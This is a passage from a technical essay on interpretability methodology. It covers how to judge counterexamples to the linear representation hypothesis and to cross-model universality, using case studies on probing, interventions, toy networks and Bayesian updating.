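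*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there was still no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. This is weaker support for linear representations than it seems, because researchers can't find such a case if they use only linear maps, and they can't trust one they find using unrestricted maps.

### Linear maps can mislead too

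The problem remains even when the maps are linear. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions, so that an intervention appears to reveal a feature the network does not use. Their example is an absurd grammar rule in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

Suppose a layer has two activations, g and n. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. The activation g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but it has no outgoing connections and so cannot affect anything. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now take the new coordinates

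u = (g + n) / 2 and v = g.

"The man" has u = −1 and v = −1, and "the woman" has u = 0 and v = 1. If we copy u = 0 from "the woman" into the sentence about the man and convert back, n becomes 2u − v = 0 + 1 = 1, and the model writes "are". The intervention makes gender (g) appear to determine the verb, although g has no effect on it.

Sutter and colleagues produced the same illusion in a real language model with a billion weights. They also found it in a more plausible case, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, 7 + 4 = 11, so 1 carries over to the tens. Using a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they could "remove" the carry from Llama 3.1 8B and make it answer 81. But the map had combined one direction that indicates whether there is a carry with another that shifts the answer by 10. Deleting both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to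 98.8 percent. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model's addition hardly depends on them, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a deleted one.

### Patterns that also appear among random concepts

Evidence for the linear representation hypothesis needs the same scrutiny as evidence against it. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the hypothesis to categories such as mammals and birds. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Gemma and reported that the members of a category form the corners of a simplex, a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. They also reported that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "mammal", is at right angles to the vector for the general concept.

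*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both regularities are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions. Gemma's space has 2,048, and two random directions in it are typically within one or two degrees of a right angle. A few random points in it almost always form a simplex. The method also first transforms the space so that the model's word vectors vary equally in all directions, which pushes them closer to right angles. Critics found the same patterns when they applied the method to categories of unrelated objects.

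A meaningless category can produce the second regularity. Suppose the vectors for "spoon", "cloud" and "tax" have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the vector for a category is the average of its members' vectors. The category of these three words then has the vector (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and "spoon" has (1, 0, 0). The step from the category to "spoon" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Multiplying the matching entries of the step and the category vector and adding the results gives 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are at an exact right angle.

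In reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added some. One baseline replaced each general concept with a random one, and the right angles disappeared. Park took this as evidence that the right angles were not simply an effect of high dimension. But Lee and colleagues point out that this contrast is almost trivial. If "mammal" is at right angles to a random vector r, then the step from r to "mammal" can't be at right angles to r, because it contains −r. The spoon category would pass this control too, because if we replace it with the average of three other words, the angle between the new category and the step to "spoon" is 120 degrees.

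In a conference presentation of the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) showed a more useful comparison. They compared the similarities between concept vectors with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and with the similarities between shuffled vectors. Shuffling breaks the link between the vectors and the words' meanings, so meaning would not explain any match with WordNet that remained after shuffling.

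The critics' result is compatible with a real hierarchy in Gemma's geometry. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text more often. From this they predicted that the main directions of variation would separate large groups, such as plants and animals, before smaller ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in Gemma and also in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from such co-occurrences. The hierarchy in Gemma is therefore real, but it could arise from word co-occurrence without a special mechanism in the model.

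### Unfinished training and single runs

The experiments with names also show how unfinished training can create a false counterexample. The largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. At step 1,000, the model could not yet do the task, but linear maps failed and a flexible non-linear map worked almost perfectly. A researcher who examined the model only at that step could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it represents the names non-linearly. To avoid this error, researchers should check that performance has levelled off and, where a sudden late change is possible, keep training well beyond that point.

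One training run can also end in an unusual solution. Even five exceptions in five runs leave it quite uncertain how typical the exception is, since a true rate of 55 percent would produce that result about 5 percent of the time. Changing the architecture is a broader test than changing the initial weights. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout, so that finding, at least, is not a quirk of one network.

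### A checklist

Most of these checks apply to supporting evidence as well as to counterexamples.

| Check | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Try other descriptions of the feature | The researchers named a property that the network does not use | Black and white in Othello |
| Try the method where the answer is known | The search failed although there was something to find | Control networks in the onion study |
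| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | The tool creates the structure it reports | Algorithms matched to random weights |
| Test on new kinds of input | The probe or map has memorized its examples | Maps that failed on new names |
| Intervene as well as probe | The information is present but unused | The one-layer Othello network |
| Delete the supposed feature | The intervention works through a route that the network does not normally use | The carried 1 |
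| Use random or shuffled concepts | The pattern comes from the space or the method | Right angles between concepts |
| Train for longer | The network has not finished learning | Networks that grokked after 20,000 steps |
| Repeat with other initial weights | One run ended in an unusual solution | Group networks with unusually high error |
| Measure the original networks in another way | The difference depends on the chosen measure | The Clock and the Pizza |

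The Othello result passed the checks with an untrained network and with interventions, but it was still misleading because of how the researchers had described the feature. Checking the description is the hardest step to complete, since nobody can list every sensible description in advance. The best safeguard is to publish the trained network so that others can try descriptions the original team did not think of. Li and colleagues had done so, which let Nanda and colleagues test the descriptions "mine" and "yours" on the same weights within a year.

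## When does an exception in a small model bear on large ones?

An exception in a small model matters for a large one if its cause is also present in the large one. Size alone is a poor guide to whether it is. Researchers first saw circular number codes in tiny networks that did modular addition, and later found them in language models with billions of weights. So far, they have found the onion code only in small recurrent networks.

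### Built, trained or deployed

Building an exception by hand shows that it is possible. If a small network learns it, that shows training can produce it. If it appears in a deployed model, it occurs in a system that people use.

| How the exception arose | Example | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | A hundred arrows of equal length in a plane, each giving the highest reading for its own feature | Networks cannot do this |
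| Learned by a toy model | Onion codes in small GRUs | Training never produces this |
| Found in a deployed model | Circles for the days of the week in Mistral 7B | Language models do not do this |

An exception lower in the table also refutes the claims above it, but an exception higher up refutes the claims below it only with a further argument. Exceptions higher in the table tend to be more certain, because whoever builds an example knows exactly what it contains, while a finding in a deployed model depends on probes and interventions that can mislead. Even a sound finding in one deployed model does not show how common the exception is.

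### An example built by hand

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq devised a hypothetical exception without training a network or writing down its weights. In it, a language model has a thousand features for animals and fifty for attributes such as size and furriness, all in the same fifty-dimensional subspace. Each animal's direction is a mixture of attribute directions. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attribute directions, for instance to infer that a furry animal in the room may trigger people's allergies.

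Two attributes are enough to see the problem. Let size be the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activations are (0.8, 0.6), which gives readings of 1 for "bear", 0.8 for size and 0.6 for furriness. Each of the three features is a single direction, and a linear calculation can read it. But if we multiply each direction by its reading and add the results, we get

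1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2),

which is twice the actual activations. Halving all the strengths corrects the total, but then they no longer match what the circuits read.

The example contradicts the assumption that activations are the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its strength. Elhage and colleagues built that assumption into their 2022 definition, and sparse autoencoders rely on it. A researcher who described Bushnaq's model only in terms of animals would need a thousand small connections for a circuit that reads size, and one who used only attributes would need fifty for a circuit that looks up elephants.

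Several readers replied that such a model has no notion of an elephant beyond its attributes. A rabbit with exactly the same attributes would be the same point in activation space, so in their view the attributes are the real features and the animals are just frequent combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that the circuits single out the animal directions, and that a description without them would be about as hard to follow as one in terms of neurons. Bushnaq suggested a variant in which each animal has a random label in fifty extra dimensions, and thought the problem would probably remain.

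Neither side could settle this by experiment because there was no network to examine. The example proves that features can be one-dimensional and linearly readable without adding up to the activations, but it doesn't show that this is very common in language models, as Bushnaq guesses. One reader proposed a condition under which training might produce it: if the training text never mentions a pink elephant, nothing forces a circuit to separate "elephant" from "grey". Someone could test this with a toy model by varying how often such combinations occur in the training data.

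### Five ways to carry over

Two models never match weight for weight, so anyone who says a finding carries over from one to the other has to say what stays the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes of comparison, inspired by how neuroscientists generalize about cell types even though brains differ.

The best-studied example is the induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head uses the earlier "A B" to predict that "B" comes next.

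| Axis | What the models have in common | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job | Induction heads appear in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | The component forms at a similar point in training | Several kinds of circuit start to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Good for induction heads, mixed for simpler heads |
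| Relational | It works with the same other components | Induction heads rely on heads that look at the preceding token |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region of weight space or activation space | Apparently untested for induction heads |

The last entry reflects Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language companion to the paper, with the caveat that such a study might exist.

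Trott tested two of the axes on the heads that attend to the preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models made for research. The models had 14 million to 410 million weights, and each size had nine training runs with different random seeds. In all sizes, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 percent of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the preceding token. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location was much less consistent. Even in the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

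Trott acknowledges that this was an easy case because the models shared an architecture and training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the output. Still, the same heads carried over well on one axis and poorly on another, so "it carries over" is too vague a claim. The axes only describe what two models share. To predict it, Trott thinks researchers need to link a model's design and training to the mechanisms it develops.

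### The cause as a bridge

A GRU with 64 numbers in its hidden state differs from a language model in too many ways to check. In a toy model, though, a researcher can change one factor at a time and see whether the exception disappears. If it does, the researcher can look for that factor in the large model. Similarly, a drug's effect on mice is informative about people if the drug acts on something that both species have.

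Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar argument about brains and artificial networks. They propose that two systems share representations to the extent that they developed under the same constraints, such as their senses, goals and training data. They argue that many differences between species, people and networks are therefore systematic. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light, which carries useful information about flowers, and people don't. The opposing view is that all capable systems approach one ideal representation of the world and their differences are errors, so an exception in a small network looks like a flaw that scale would remove. Bosch and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from perception, so it supports their way of reasoning more than any prediction about language models.

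If the cause of the exception in the small model is also present in the large one, we should expect the exception there too, unless something counteracts it. The absence of that cause is weaker evidence that the large model lacks the exception, because the exception might arise in another way.

### From clock faces to language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports circles in three general language models that were adding ordinary numbers. This is evidence that the circles in toy models of modular addition were not just a product of that task, in which numbers wrap around. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent.

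Kantamneni and Tegmark described the activations for a number a as a linear combination of nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair traces a circle once every T steps. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

For the sum 37 + 25, each step on the circle with T = 10 is 36 degrees, so 37 lies at 252 degrees and 25 at 180, ignoring full turns. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 62. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 133.2 and 90 degrees, and their sum, 223.2, is the position of 62 itself.

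"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum, such as 12 + 25, and replacing the activations for 12 with those the helix predicts for 37. In the most responsive layer, this raised the score of the new answer, 62 in this example, by 7.2 on average. Inserting the real activations for 37 raised it by 8.3, while those predicted by a general-purpose linear summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.1 and those predicted by a polynomial by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the method's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

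The helix is only a partial explanation. It did worse than the general summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The helix for the answer also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Finding the angle of the answer doesn't show how the helices were combined, because the Pizza algorithm also ends with this angle. The toy models therefore predicted the circular representation and its use in addition, but the circuit that does the adding remains uncertain.

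### Why the circles carried over

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what makes these codes form. They trained transformers with 300 million weights only on addition, using tokens of up to three digits, so a nine-digit number takes up three tokens. If the last groups are 567 and 678, their sum is 1,245, so the network has to write 245, which is the sum modulo 1,000, and carry the 1. In a second experiment, every number and every sum was at most 999, so each fitted into a single token and nothing wrapped around.

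The long sums produced circular codes with both training algorithms tested, and a linear probe could identify a number's parity and last digit almost perfectly. With the short sums, the codes depended on the training algorithm and the random seed, and the probe did no better than guessing.

Even the sizes of the circles depended on the task. Training on sums written in base 10 gave readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10, base 15 gave them for 3, 5 and 15, and base 16 gave none. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits addition modulo 10 into addition modulo 2 and modulo 5 but cannot split addition modulo 16, because 2 is the only prime factor of 16.

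Arithmetic is not the only cause, because networks trained on ordinary web text also learned codes from which a probe could read the last digit. A transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the researchers swapped numbers between texts, so that they no longer fitted their context, the score fell to 29. An LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) of about the same size, trained on the same text, stayed at chance. It improved when the researchers added connections that let activations bypass a layer, so architecture made a difference that size could not explain.

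Fu and colleagues also found a weaker resemblance that is easy to mistake for a stronger one. In every system they examined, the numbers showed a pattern that repeats every ten steps, even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Such a pattern doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the last digit. Suppose a network stores each two-digit number as the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 7 then have values one higher, on average, than numbers ending in 6, which produces a repeating pattern. But 37 and 46 are both stored as 10, so no probe can tell them apart. Anyone who claims that a toy finding has carried over should therefore test more than the repeating pattern.

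### Would a large model learn an onion code?

Only the small GRUs depended on the onion code, which suggests that large models have no use for it.

But Csordás and colleagues, who attributed the code to a lack of room, argue that large language models might also lack room, because they hold an enormous number of features in a comparatively small activation space. Their networks also learned the code easily with 16-bit numbers, so low numerical precision was little obstacle.

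The formula k log(m/k), which Garg and colleagues discuss for k active features out of m, can be used to roughly compare how much room each network needs. For the repeat task, k is 9 and m is 270, which gives about 31, compared with 64 numbers in the GRU's hidden state. Suppose a language model has 4,096 activations and a million features. With 100 features active at once, the formula gives about 920, so the model has more room to spare than the GRU. With 1,000 active, it gives about 6,900, so the model has less. Nobody knows which number of active features is more realistic. *Representational Capacity* (2026) adds another unknown, concluding that a model's capacity depends on both its dimensions and how much overlap between features it allows after training.

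A stronger reason for doubt is that a transformer, unlike a GRU, doesn't have to compress a sequence into one state, because its attention heads can attend to every earlier token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia models copy from a repeated sequence, which is close to the task the GRUs had. The copying relied on induction heads together with heads that attend to the preceding token.

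*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also provides some direct evidence about how attention heads represent position. It describes heads that write position as a smooth curve along two fixed axes. The length of the vector they write is only weakly related to position, whereas in an onion code it would depend strongly on position.

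An onion code is therefore most likely to appear in a language model that carries a fixed-size state through the text, as Mamba and other state space models do. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about such models. One could also give the largest GRUs longer sequences until they run out of capacity. If they then came to depend on the onion code, that would mean it had disappeared in larger networks because they had enough capacity for the original task.

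### Different circuits with a shared core

Research on language models has also changed what counts as an exception to universality. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They varied only how common the copied words were. Their search method tests connections one by one and keeps those whose removal would noticeably change the output.

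Most of the variation between the circuits for rare and common words came from the search used to find them. In the largest model, two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average 37 percent of the connections that occurred in either, while two circuits for words of the same frequency shared 39 percent. In every model above 70 million weights, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare words helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones.

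The method can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed, by deleting components, that the rules relied on different parts of the model. The same analysis distinguished the two rules.

Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found that many of them explained the same behaviour equally well. This was an exception to the idea that each behaviour has one circuit, and it later turned up in models with more than a billion weights too. A plausible cause is redundancy, which both small and large networks have. If either of two connections can do the same job, a circuit search may keep one or the other.

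Makou and colleagues compared circuits within each model, so they did not show that different models share a mechanism. But their result weakens one kind of evidence against a shared mechanism, namely that the models' circuits have different connections. Two such circuits may still compute the same thing, so a critic of universality needs to test whether they are interchangeable.

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two independently trained models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For each of 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, Wilam looked for neurons that respond to the construct itself. Neurons for a "for" loop, for example, should respond to the loop but not to the word "for" in a comment.

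Ranking the constructs by how many such neurons they have gave similar results in both models, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The clearest signal came at different relative depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen but in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The circuits for six basic Python constructs also grew differently from layer to layer. Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none before layer 10 and then a steady rise.

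This pattern is consistent with shared causes. Both models had to predict the same two languages, and in both, the share of neurons specific to Rust constructs was two to three times the share specific to Python ones. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax. Nothing in the task requires a particular layer, and Trott's small models also varied more in where a mechanism forms than in other respects, so a claim about a particular layer is especially unlikely to hold for all models. With only two models, though, Wilam cannot say which difference between them moved the circuits. Wilam also tested the effect of deleting the neurons only in Qwen and only for Python, where four of seven constructs gave a clear result.

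### Discounting in both directions

Anyone who discounts a counterexample because it comes from a small network must discount supporting evidence from small networks by the same amount. If a GRU with 64 numbers in its hidden state is not evidence about language models, then neither is the network with two activations in which Elhage and colleagues showed how directions can share a space. Likewise, anyone who cites the Clock algorithm in a one-layer transformer as support for universality can't consistently dismiss the Pizza algorithm as a quirk of one-layer transformers.

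The rule concerns only a toy model's relevance to large ones, so a small network can still refute a claim about all networks.

It is reasonable to treat results from small models unequally if a specific difference in cause justifies it. Transformers can look back at earlier tokens, which is a reason to doubt that they need onion codes. That reason has no bearing on Elhage and colleagues' network, which does not read sequences. But anyone who uses such a reason has to apply it to all the relevant evidence. The larger GRUs stored each position in its own linear subspace, which a defender of linear representations might cite as support. Those networks had the same architecture and task as the small ones, so a defender who sets aside the onion code because GRUs cannot look back must set aside the linear subspaces too.

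## How far should one counterexample lower confidence in a claim?

Bayes' rule shows how far a reported counterexample should lower confidence in a claim. Using it requires estimates of how likely the report would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the claims in these disputes.

### Updating a strict claim

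The rule starts from a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and produces a posterior, the probability after seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form that suits a test of a single claim:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

H is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true.

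Suppose H is the claim that all networks of some kind represent every feature as a direction, and we give it a prior of 0.30. A team then reports a convincing exception. If the claim is true, the report must be due to an error, such as a badly described feature. Say the chance of that is 0.10. If the claim is false, the team might still have looked in the wrong place, so say the chance of a convincing report is 0.60. The posterior is

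0.30 × 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.03 / 0.45 ≈ 0.07.

A genuine exception would lower the claim's probability to zero, so the remaining 0.07 is the probability that the claim is true and the report is wrong. If the team's checks had cut the chance of a false report from 0.10 to 0.01, the posterior would be below 0.01. If a false report were as likely as a true one, at 0.60, the posterior would stay at 0.30, because the report would be equally likely whether the claim was true or false.

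The calculation is simpler with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are 3 to 7. The report is six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so it lowers the odds to 1 to 14, a probability of about 0.07. Someone who started at 0.90, with odds of 9 to 1, would end at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60. The two readers can therefore agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about whether the claim is probably true. A second report would lower the odds by another factor of six only if it did not rely on the same possibly faulty method.

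A search that finds no exception is also evidence. If the team had searched and reported none, the same estimates would give a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40), or about 0.49.

The rule does not determine the prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any prior consistent with the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, roughly by spreading confidence evenly unless there is a reason not to. Either way, a prior has to be for one definite claim, so the linear representation hypothesis does not have a single prior if, as Yao and colleagues argue, it is a family of hypotheses.

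Popper wanted a refutation to count decisively against a theory, whereas Bayesians only adjust their confidence in it. *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science* notes that no amount of evidence makes a Bayesian switch from not accepting a theory to accepting it.

### Updating a claim about a rate

A claim about how often a pattern holds needs a different calculation, because one exception does not contradict it. Let p be the unknown share of settings in which the pattern holds, where a setting is a combination of architecture, model size, task and training method. We need a distribution over the possible values of p instead of a single probability.

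The beta distribution is a convenient prior for p. Beta(a, b) weights each value of p in proportion to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a / (a + b). Beta(9, 1) has a mean of 0.90, so someone with this prior gives a new setting a 90 percent chance of complying. An exception has probability 1 − p, so if the next setting is an exception, Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by 1 − p. That raises b by one and gives Beta(9, 2), with a mean of 9/11, or about 0.82. Each setting that complies raises a by one in the same way.

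| Evidence | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 |
| One exception | Beta(9, 2) | 0.82 |
| One exception and 19 comparable settings that comply | Beta(28, 2) | 0.93 |
| One exception counted at a fifth of its weight | Beta(9, 1.2) | 0.88 |

In the third row, the expected rate rises even though the exception is genuine, because 19 out of 20 is higher than the rate we expected under the prior. The same exception would refute a strict claim, even if the claim held in the other 19 settings.

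The size of the drop also depends on how much evidence the prior represents. Beta(90, 10) has the same mean as Beta(9, 1), 0.9, but represents ten times as many cases, so one exception lowers its mean only to 0.89.

The effect of a counterexample also depends on the rate the claim asserts. Under Beta(9, 1), one exception cuts the probability that at least 90 percent of settings comply from 61 to 26 percent, but it lowers the probability that more than half comply only from 99.8 to 98.9 percent. The exception should therefore make a defender doubt a claim about "at least 90 percent" of settings but barely reduce their confidence in a claim about "most."

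### Counting a remote case for less

The last row of the table is for an exception from a very different setting, such as a small recurrent network when the claim is about language models. Its method comes from medical statistics, where researchers combine a new trial with earlier ones by raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. They call the result a power prior. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains that a power of 0 ignores the earlier data and a power of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update.

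For yes-or-no data, the formula in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* multiplies the earlier counts by the power. With a power of one fifth, the exception adds 0.2 to b instead of 1, and the mean becomes 9/10.2, or about 0.88. Five such exceptions count as much as one from a setting close to the target.

The discount assumes the claim fails at about the same rate in both settings. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* states this assumption and adds that the major criticism of the method is the difficulty of choosing the power. If the claim fails far more often in toy networks than in language models, a discount only makes the error build up more slowly. Fifty exceptions from toy networks, each counted at a fifth, would lower the mean from 0.90 to 9/20, or 0.45, even if no language model had ever been an exception.

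That danger is real because toy networks take so little compute to train. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for down-weighting earlier data, and both apply here. A very large older dataset can overwhelm a small recent one, and the two may differ in how researchers ran the experiments or chose the samples.

The discount should also apply to supporting cases, and the estimate may then be the same as without it. Suppose the Beta(9, 1) prior itself came from toy networks. Discounting both the prior and the counterexample gives Beta(1.8, 0.4), whose mean is 0.82, the same as with no discount, though the reader is less certain of it.

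### Which cases come to light

These calculations go wrong if the reported cases are a biased selection. Researchers look for exceptions because they are surprising, and surprising results are easier to publish. Suppose a claim holds in 95 percent of settings and researchers test 200 of them. They find 10 exceptions and publish all of them, but publish only 19 of the 190 results that fit the claim. A reader who counted the 29 published cases would conclude that about a third of settings are exceptions.

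Selective reporting also affects strict claims. If a team runs independent tests in 20 settings, each with a 10 percent chance of producing a false exception, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the team reports only that it found an exception, readers who don't know about the other 19 tests will lower their confidence in the claim from 0.30 to 0.07, while those who do know should lower it only to about 0.27, even if the tests were certain to find an exception to a false claim.

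When a claim allows no exceptions, researchers can recheck a reported exception with another method. If it is genuine, it refutes the claim however many settings the team searched. For a claim about a rate, readers also need to know how many settings the team tested and how many showed the claimed pattern, so it helps that the study of onion codes reported results for all six network sizes.

Confirmations are also a biased selection. The famous word-vector analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", are an early case. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites Church and others, who argued that such examples were often cherry-picked. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, completed 75 percent of analogies like this correctly in one test but less than 30 percent in a larger one.

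Some confirmations come from methods that could hardly have found anything else. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, describes any activations as a sum of directions, even activations that form a circle. If it were equally likely to produce an interpretable direction whether or not the underlying feature was linear, finding one would not be evidence of linearity. A linear probe is more informative because it can fail. Lee and colleagues warn that researchers who try only linear methods cannot rule out that non-linear ones would have worked better.

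Lee and colleagues' survey lists 11 papers with supporting examples of the linear representation hypothesis and six with counterexamples. Nearly 40 papers use the hypothesis to justify a linear method. Researchers did not choose the examples and counterexamples at random, so the counts of 11 and six don't imply that about 65 percent of features are linear. Several of the counterexamples concern days, months and numbers, which researchers had reason to expect would form circles or spirals.

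### Testing linearity statistically

One could try to avoid these problems with a formal statistical test, which measures how often results at least as extreme as the observed ones would occur if a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, were true. Lee and colleagues found only two papers that treat the linear representation hypothesis this way.

Guo and colleagues tested whether a model's vector for a sentence is the sum of vectors for the concepts in it. They took 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre" and averaged the vectors of sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gave 90 averages. They left out one average at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the rest, and added up the relevant ones to predict the missing average. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure 100 times with shuffled labels.

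With the correct labels, the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59 percent of the time for SBERT, a model that produces sentence vectors, and 52 percent of the time for a Llama model. With shuffled labels, the figures were 4 and 5 percent, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

An untrained version of BERT, an older language model, shows why the baseline was necessary. Its predicted and actual vectors had a similarity of 0.988, where 1 is perfect, but shuffled labels gave the same figure because all the vectors were nearly alike. The right combination was among the nearest five 44 percent of the time in the untrained model, compared with 48 percent after full training. Some of the additive structure may therefore come from the words in the sentences and the design of the network, not from anything the model learned.

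*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) starts from a theorem that a classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy represents the hidden properties of images linearly. The theorem assumes that each class has a central point on a sphere of hidden properties, that individual images scatter around that point in a von Mises–Fisher distribution (a kind of bell curve), and that different properties always give different images.

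They tested the idea on two image classifiers, using human labels for properties such as brightness and shape. In most cases a linear decoder predicted the label significantly better than the chance level of 50 percent. The significance threshold was 0.05 divided by 85, to allow for the number of comparisons. But for some properties, including brightness, decoding also worked on untrained networks and on the raw images.

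A separate test on simpler images left out periodic properties such as orientation, partly because networks may represent these on a curved surface. The paper states this openly, and there was a technical reason for it, but leaving these properties out means the test could not have found the best-known kind of exception.

One of Lee and colleagues' two objections to such tests is that the null hypothesis has to specify what activations would look like without linear representations, which nobody knows. Rejecting it therefore doesn't establish that the representations are linear. In Guo and colleagues' test, the null hypothesis is that concepts and vectors are unrelated, which a partly linear representation would also refute. Even a curve can look linear in this kind of comparison, since the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.96 with their squares. Reizinger and colleagues' comparison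 with chance is just as weak a test, because a decoder that was right 55 percent of the time would pass with enough examples.

The other objection is that the tests depend on assumptions about how the data are distributed. This applies to Reizinger and colleagues' theorem. When they drew the hidden properties in their simulated data from a Laplace distribution instead of the one the theorem assumes, a linear map recovered 85 percent of the variation in those properties, down from 99.8 percent. With a normal distribution, it still recovered 99.6 percent. The objection is weaker against Guo and colleagues, because shuffling labels doesn't require a particular distribution.

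In Bayesian terms, the first objection is that "all features are linear" and its relevant rival, "most features are roughly linear and some are not", both predict that real labels will do better than shuffled ones. The tests are therefore strong evidence for some linear structure, which few people doubted, but hardly any evidence about the exceptions.

### Limits of the arithmetic

The update for rates treats the settings as random draws from a fixed population. But there is no list of all settings to draw from, and researchers choose networks that are available and tasks they know how to analyse. The rate also depends on which settings are counted. For example, Merullo and colleagues found good linear maps much more consistently for common facts than for rare ones, so a sample of famous capitals would give a higher rate than a sample of obscure stars.

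Settings can also be too similar to count as separate cases. If the 20 settings in the table were variations on a few designs, each might carry only a fifth of the information of an independent case. The counts of 19 and 1 would then shrink to 3.8 and 0.2, and the mean would be 0.91 instead of 0.93.

The population of models also keeps changing. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers gather evidence. Evidence for linear representations in one language model does not guarantee that a model with new training data or a new architecture will have them. One response is to give evidence less weight as it ages, though how quickly to do so is a matter of judgement. If we count Beta(28, 2) at half its weight, it becomes Beta(14, 1). The mean is the same, but the next exception lowers it to 0.88 instead of 0.90. A claim that rests on older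 models should therefore be more sensitive to an exception in a new one.

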